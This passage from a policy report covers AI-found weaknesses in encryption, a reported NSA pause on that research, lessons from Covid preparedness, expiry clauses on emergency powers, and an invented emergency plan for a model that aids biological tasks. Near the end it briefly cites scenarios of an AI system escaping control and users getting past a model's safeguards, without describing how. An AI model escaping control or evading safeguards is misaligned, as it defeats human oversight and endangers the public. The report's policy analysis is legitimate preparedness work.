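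Soghoian collected guesses about the discovery. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advice that it might be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was "broken". Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Yet the NSA suggested in its guidance that larger versions of RSA might serve as a stopgap.

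Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when somebody finds an attack that takes less work than expected, even if the attack is still too slow to use. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, but a network of computers doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. If later improvements cut the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same network would need two weeks. An algorithm can therefore be "broken" and still face "no immediate threat", and the public cannot tell how close the secret attacks are to being practical.

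The uncertainty itself did some damage. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Naming the algorithm would have calmed some people, but it would also have shown every capable attacker where to start.

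### The reported research pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. Private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. Everything known about the pause comes from anonymous sources, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

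Reuters went further the same day. Two people familiar with the matter told it that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google had brought its work nearly to a standstill in November, and one of the two said Anthropic had been waiting since October. An earlier New York Times report said the NSA wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

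| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI found weaknesses in encryption now in use | The companies and US agencies, publicly |
| The weaknesses are no immediate threat | The companies and US agencies, publicly, without evidence that outsiders can check |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Anonymous sources in several news reports |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied | Two anonymous sources |
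| Officials rejected or held back unreleased models | VandeHei, without a named source |

The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results. His comment suggests that officials have set some limits, but it does not confirm a pause, and the companies' joint statement does not mention one. The statement defends testing models' code-breaking abilities before release and cites the argument that slowing research will not stop adversaries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

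VandeHei's claim about unreleased models deserves more caution. The article gives no names, dates or reasons, and "rejected" might mean anything from a ban to a request for better safeguards. If the claim is accurate, officials have been running something close to the preclearance system that the June executive order disclaimed.

The pause may also become permanent policy. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving itself a "first look" at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Foreign staff would need exemptions, and some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

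Giving the NSA a first look would also add to its conflict of interest as both code-breaker and defender. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian considers that process biased. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking for the government.

### Whether to stop looking

The first argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' results, and the companies police their own security. A mathematical method may fit in a few pages, which makes it much easier to steal than a large AI model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. If defenders need years to switch, every new attack a company discovers adds to what a thief could use against them.

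Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust an algorithm only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Soghoian similarly told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her.

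The main question is how soon a rival could find the same weaknesses without stealing them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. But Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable models in the world, so a rival may need longer. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead, but that probably exaggerates the loss, because the 90 days refers to general ability and the companies can keep improving their models while cryptography research is paused.

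A pause also does not protect the findings the companies already have. Protecting them requires better security, and the companies say they have restricted access to their most capable models and tightened protection around them.

The world is moving quickly to new cryptographic algorithms, so this is a bad time to stop testing them. Willison quotes Green's argument from July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because engineers were already changing systems. Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices after its November results, although Goldwasser notes that the proposed attack would need astronomical quantum resources.

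The NSA could narrow its request, asking companies to stop looking for better attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, which are already due to be replaced, but to continue testing the post-quantum standards under tight security. A serious flaw in the new standards would be even more tempting to steal, but defenders need to learn of it before they finish switching. The NSA may already allow this testing. Anthropic published its lattice work more than a month after its pause reportedly began, so either it had finished the research earlier or the pause allowed it.

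### Checking the switch and the pause

The faster switch looks proportionate, because organisations had to replace the old algorithms anyway and would benefit even if the secret findings turned out to be minor. The main drawback is the risk of outages, and outsiders cannot judge how much of that risk is worth taking without knowing how close the attacks are to working.

The pause is much harder to judge because the public does not know how broad a halt the NSA asked for. Stopping a few dangerous experiments for two months could be very reasonable, but stopping an entire field could do more harm than good. When officials paused virus research in 2014, researchers could at least read the wording and complain that it was too broad.

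Anthropic and OpenAI have made a public promise about the switch. In July 2027, anyone can check part of it by connecting to their websites and seeing which algorithms the servers offer. Their internal systems are harder to inspect. The pause seems credible in that the companies reportedly did what the NSA wanted, but outsiders can't check whether they are still doing it. Officials can also change the terms without anyone noticing, as they can with the unpublished federal framework for testing models.

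Engineers can make much of the switch reversible by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. If somebody breaks the new algorithm, users are no worse off than before, provided the old one still holds. Ivezic reports that NIST's October guidance confirmed a way to certify such combinations for key agreement. The exception is devices with fixed hardware, where reversing the switch is expensive.

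The NSA could lift the pause with a phone call, but no report mentions when or under what conditions the pause would end. It could last until 2035 if officials are waiting until the switch is complete, or it might end within months if they are waiting for better security at the companies.

Officials could, without helping a thief, publish the pause's start date, its next review date and the kinds of work it exempts. The companies could seal their reports and publish a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anybody altered the text. When the companies release the reports, cryptographers could confirm that the text is unchanged and judge whether "no immediate threat" had been a fair description.

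## Preparing for surprises the plan does not cover

US officials wrote their encryption plan to prepare for quantum computers, but it still gave them something useful to recommend when AI found weaknesses first. Health officials got less from their plans in early 2020. They had a White House playbook for new diseases and the findings of a large pandemic exercise from the previous summer, but they still improvised much of the response to Covid-19.

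### A playbook made mostly of questions

Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, finished the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The playbook listed new coronaviruses among the germs of most concern and set triggers, such as the first human case of a germ that could cause a pandemic. It also advised officials to think early about emergency funding and medical supplies. But it was mainly a guide to which questions to ask, which agencies to consult and which decisions to consider.

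Officials briefed the Trump administration on the National Security Council's pandemic playbook in 2017, but the administration never fully adopted it, according to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020). The next year John Bolton, then national security adviser, disbanded the team that kept it, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. In March 2020 a council official called the document "quite dated" and said newer policies had replaced it. Politico, in an article reposted as beSpacific's *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook*, found that the administration was behind the playbook's timeline in detecting outbreaks and seeking money. It was also late to consider the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry to supply what it needs.

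The Covid Crisis Group, a panel led by the former director of the 9/11 Commission, thought people had made too much of the neglected playbook. The panel wrote, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023), that the playbook "did not actually diagram any plays" and was "a blank page" on how to contain a pandemic. Following the playbook's timeline would still have got money and supplies moving sooner, but officials would have had to work out for themselves how to test millions of people or keep schools open.

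### An exercise that found the right problems

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US health department, HHS, ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of H7N9 bird flu out of China. The exercise started at a point 47 days after the first US case, when 110 million Americans were forecast to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

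HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that federal plans put HHS in charge, but the department could not order other departments to act or pay them for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and participants in the exercise did not know how they could use the Defense Production Act. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, kept their information in different systems and sent the White House separate briefings.

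According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the administration then did little about many of these lessons. It had only about five months before the first real case, though, and Congress controlled the money. HSGAC (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, counted more than ten other recommendations, going back to 2007, that nobody had carried out. The staff had a partisan reason to criticise the Trump administration, but they blamed several earlier ones too.

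The national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 masks in January 2020, less than 1% of the 1.7 billion that officials had estimated health workers would need at minimum in a pandemic. On 18 March the president told FEMA to take over from HHS the next day, a handover that no pandemic plan covered. One FEMA official described "reorganizing the government in two hours".

Handing control to FEMA was a reasonable answer to the problem the exercise had exposed, since FEMA had a disaster fund and regional offices. Officials later noticed improvements. But they could have decided calmly in the autumn of 2019 whether to make that change.

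HSGAC also criticised planners for concentrating on flu from 2005 to 2019. Planning for the wrong virus mattered for testing, because laboratories needed a new test and the first official kit failed, which caused a delay of at least three weeks. It mattered much less for the problems with masks, money and leadership, which would have occurred in a flu pandemic too. Much of the failure in early 2020 therefore came from known gaps rather than from the surprise.

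Improvisation worked better where people had something to build on. The government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, produced a vaccine in record time after years of federal spending on research. In San Antonio, a charity and a blood bank set up a laboratory that tested samples in batches and returned results in about 12 hours, which helped schools reopen. Where testing was scarce, officials relied on closures and other broad measures. The Covid Crisis Group concluded that without better tools "only blunt instruments were left". Similarly, a regulator who cannot test an AI model quickly may have little choice but to restrict the whole product.

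### Whether better-prepared countries did better

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2. If preparation helps, high-scoring countries should have lost fewer people to Covid-19.

Early studies found no such benefit. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with reported deaths per million people. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths (the correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Age was a better predictor. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, while the index did not usefully predict deaths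 after adjustment for age and other differences.

Reported deaths are a poor measure, though, because countries that are bad at detecting disease also undercount its victims. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimated that high-income countries recorded 74.6% of their Covid-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa only 8.8% (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, 2024). If two countries with these recording rates each lost 1,000 people per million, one would report 746 deaths per million and the other 88, so the better-prepared country's death rate would look more than eight times as high.

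After correcting for undercounting, age and income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher score on the index was associated with 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days. At 300 days the figure was 10.3%, and the uncertainty range just reached zero. These results depend on modelled estimates of the true death toll, and one of the researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

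A study's end date could also reverse its conclusion about whether higher scores went with fewer deaths. In the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted all deaths above the normal level in 59 countries instead of relying on reported Covid-19 deaths. Higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They concluded that the index mostly measures wealth and strong institutions. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so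 their result doesn't rule one out. The parts of the index most clearly linked to fewer deaths were early detection and the "risk environment", which includes how well a government functions.

Preparation probably helped, but much less than people expected from the rankings. The index measures what a country could do, and the US score did not reflect whether American leaders would use those abilities or agree on who was in charge.

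### Limits to set before an emergency

Legislators cannot foresee every danger, but they can decide in advance how officials may act when no plan fits. One way is to give officials standing emergency powers with limits.

The law should name the person who decides and give that person enough money and authority to act. The Crimson Contagion exercise showed that a title alone is not enough. The 2020 pandemic response had no settled leader. HHS, a White House task force and FEMA each led it within three months, and the head of HHS's preparedness office learned of a new role from a news report.

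The decision-maker should also give reasons in writing. During the exercise, state officials could not tell why HHS had stopped seasonal flu vaccination or why federal officials had refused their requests for supplies. Even a one-page explanation would have let them object to a mistake or plan around a refusal.

The first step should be narrow by default and have a date for reconsidering it, because narrow rules can fail too. Until 27 February 2020, federal health officials generally limited coronavirus tests to people who had been to China or met a confirmed patient. Data from early February showed that most cases outside China had no link to travel there. With a weekly review, officials might have widened the rule two or three weeks sooner.

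Courts can check whether officials have stayed within their powers, but how quickly they rule varies widely. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills less than two months after it began, but users of Tornado Cash waited more than two years for an appeals court to rule on the sanctions against it. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so Anthropic would have had few legal arguments against the June 2026 order. An emergency law could guarantee a hearing within a week and let judges see secret evidence in private.

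### What happens when the date arrives

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a measure unless somebody renews it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency lapses after a year, but the president can renew it simply by publishing a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 to keep an emergency on the Mexican border in force. President Biden signed the resolution that Congress passed to end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023.

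| Measure with an expiry date | Who could extend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | The president, by notice | Renewed every year for decades |
| US ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Congress, by a new law | Expired in 2004 |
| 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, 2001 | Congress, by a new law | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
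| Emergency powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Most had expired by March 2022 |

These four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that expiry dates work better when the person using a power cannot extend it alone. Legislators may also use the date to make a temporary power permanent, as they did with parts of the Patriot Act.

The renewal procedure matters more than the expiry date. If each renewal has the same probability r, a measure lasts 1/(1 − r) terms on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials can renew a 14-day order with a signature and do so 98% of the time. The order lasts 50 terms on average, or 700 days. A one-year order with a 50% chance of each renewal lasts two years on average, or 730 days, which is only 30 days longer.

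In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued for the ratchet hypothesis, which says that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but does not return to its earlier path. New agencies acquire staff and supporters, courts accept new precedents, and the public gets used to the change. For example, American employers began withholding income tax from wages during the Second World War and still do.

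The hypothesis is hard to test because governments also grow for other reasons, and some emergency powers disappear. Congress let most wartime price controls end soon after the war. A measure may also last because it works, as with federal deposit insurance, which began as a temporary scheme in the 1930s. An expiry date is useful even then, because the measure's supporters have to defend it with evidence gathered since the crisis.

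Expiry dates create work because someone has to review each power before it lapses. About three dozen US states passed sunset laws from 1976 onwards, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws. Reviewing every minor licensing board took a lot of time and usually ended in renewal. Legislators should therefore save expiry dates for powers that could do real harm if they lasted, and give reviewers enough staff to examine them. Trading halts don't need these reviews because they end automatically.

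### Building capacity before writing rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a similar idea to AI. They expect governments to predict the technology badly, so they want few binding rules for now and extensive preparation. Governments would collect safety information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard against theft and hire experts. A "reserve corps" of specialists from private companies could advise officials in an emergency.

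The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that one abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also use California's SB 1047 to show how quickly a fixed rule can go out of date. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million.

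Their argument about spending is less convincing. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure, because the other 5% could affect the most important invention in history. Almost any proposal passes that test, so it doesn't help a government choose between hiring 50 biologists and building another testing laboratory. The pandemic exercise would be a better guide, because it showed which shortages stopped people from doing their jobs.

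Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that officials who have emergency powers will use them when they aren't needed. They left out a broad expansion of these powers, partly because they believed the government was already abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic. They are right to be wary, but the June 2026 order relied on an old law, so declining to create new powers would not have prevented it. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting the existing powers with deadlines, written reasons and court hearings.

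Other work covers what officials would do in the first days of a surprise. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three scenarios: an AI system escaping control, a foreign state stealing a model, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The same year, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies, in which participants talked through an invented incident. CISA used the results in a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems.

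Exercises like these are cheap, and companies may speak more openly about an imaginary failure than a real one. Their main weakness, as Crimson Contagion shows, is that they can identify a problem without making anyone fix it. Each finding should have a named owner and a deadline, and the next exercise should begin by checking whether the owner met it. Organisers should also change an important fact halfway through, so that participants cannot succeed just by following the plan.

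### A one-page plan for an invented surprise

Suppose university researchers ask 40 people with no laboratory training to attempt a harmless task that is about as difficult as one step in making a biological weapon. Twelve of the 20 who use a new AI model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who use only a web search. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The company that makes the model runs it on its own computers, and millions of people use it. The plan below assumes that Congress has passed a law allowing the steps in it.

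| Part of the plan | What it says |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible report that a public model helps untrained people complete a task on a list officials share with developers |
| Who decides | The head of the government's AI testing centre, or a named deputy |
| Evidence needed | For the first step, records of a fair comparison with people using other tools. For anything broader, confirmation from two outside testers |
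| First 24 hours | The official calls the developer's duty officer, and the developer blocks help with this task for unvetted users |
| By 48 hours | Testers check whether other public models give the same help. If they do, their developers must block it too |
| By 72 hours | The official confirms, narrows or lifts the block, and publishes reasons without technical details |
| Escalation | If testers get past the block, the developer stops all advanced laboratory help for unvetted users. If that fails, the official may suspend the model for seven days, with a second official's agreement |
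| Exemptions | Vetted hospitals, health agencies and laboratories keep access from the start. Others get an answer within two working days |
| Exit condition | The block stops 99% of dangerous test requests in two separate rounds, or a larger study finds no clear advantage over a web search |
| Court review | The developer or an affected user can get a hearing within seven days |
| Expiry | The order ends after 14 days. The official can extend it once, for 14 days, by publishing new evidence. Only Congress can extend it further |

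The study is small, but it justifies a narrow block that most users will never notice. It would not justify suspending the model, because the task is only one step and the researchers may have made a mistake. The testers' work in the first two days also shows whether restricting one company's product achieves anything when competitors offer the same help, a question left open in June 2026.

When the order expires, the government can no longer require the developer to keep its filter. The developer can still keep it, and its own safety policy may require it to.

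Now suppose the developer published the model's files a month ago and thousands of people have copies. The block no longer works, and officials cannot suspend the copies. The exit condition is useless too, since it depends on a filter.

The rest of the plan still helps, because the official knows who is in charge and has testers ready to check the report. The 48-hour comparison becomes more important, because it shows whether the published model is the only source of the help. The official must then improvise, perhaps by asking websites to stop offering the files and requiring suppliers of certain laboratory materials to check new customers. The existing limits can apply to that requirement too. The official publishes reasons by the third day, exempts customers the suppliers have already vetted, and states a new exit condition, such as a permanent screening system that suppliers have tested.

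The 28-day maximum is most likely to cause trouble. Suppliers probably could not build a good screening system in a month, and the copies would still be in circulation when the checks lapsed. If a dangerous order went through during the gap, nobody could reverse it. The plan should allow a longer limit, perhaps 180 days, for narrow checks on materials when officials cannot recall the model. A judge should have to approve the longer period, and broader restrictions should still end after 28 days.
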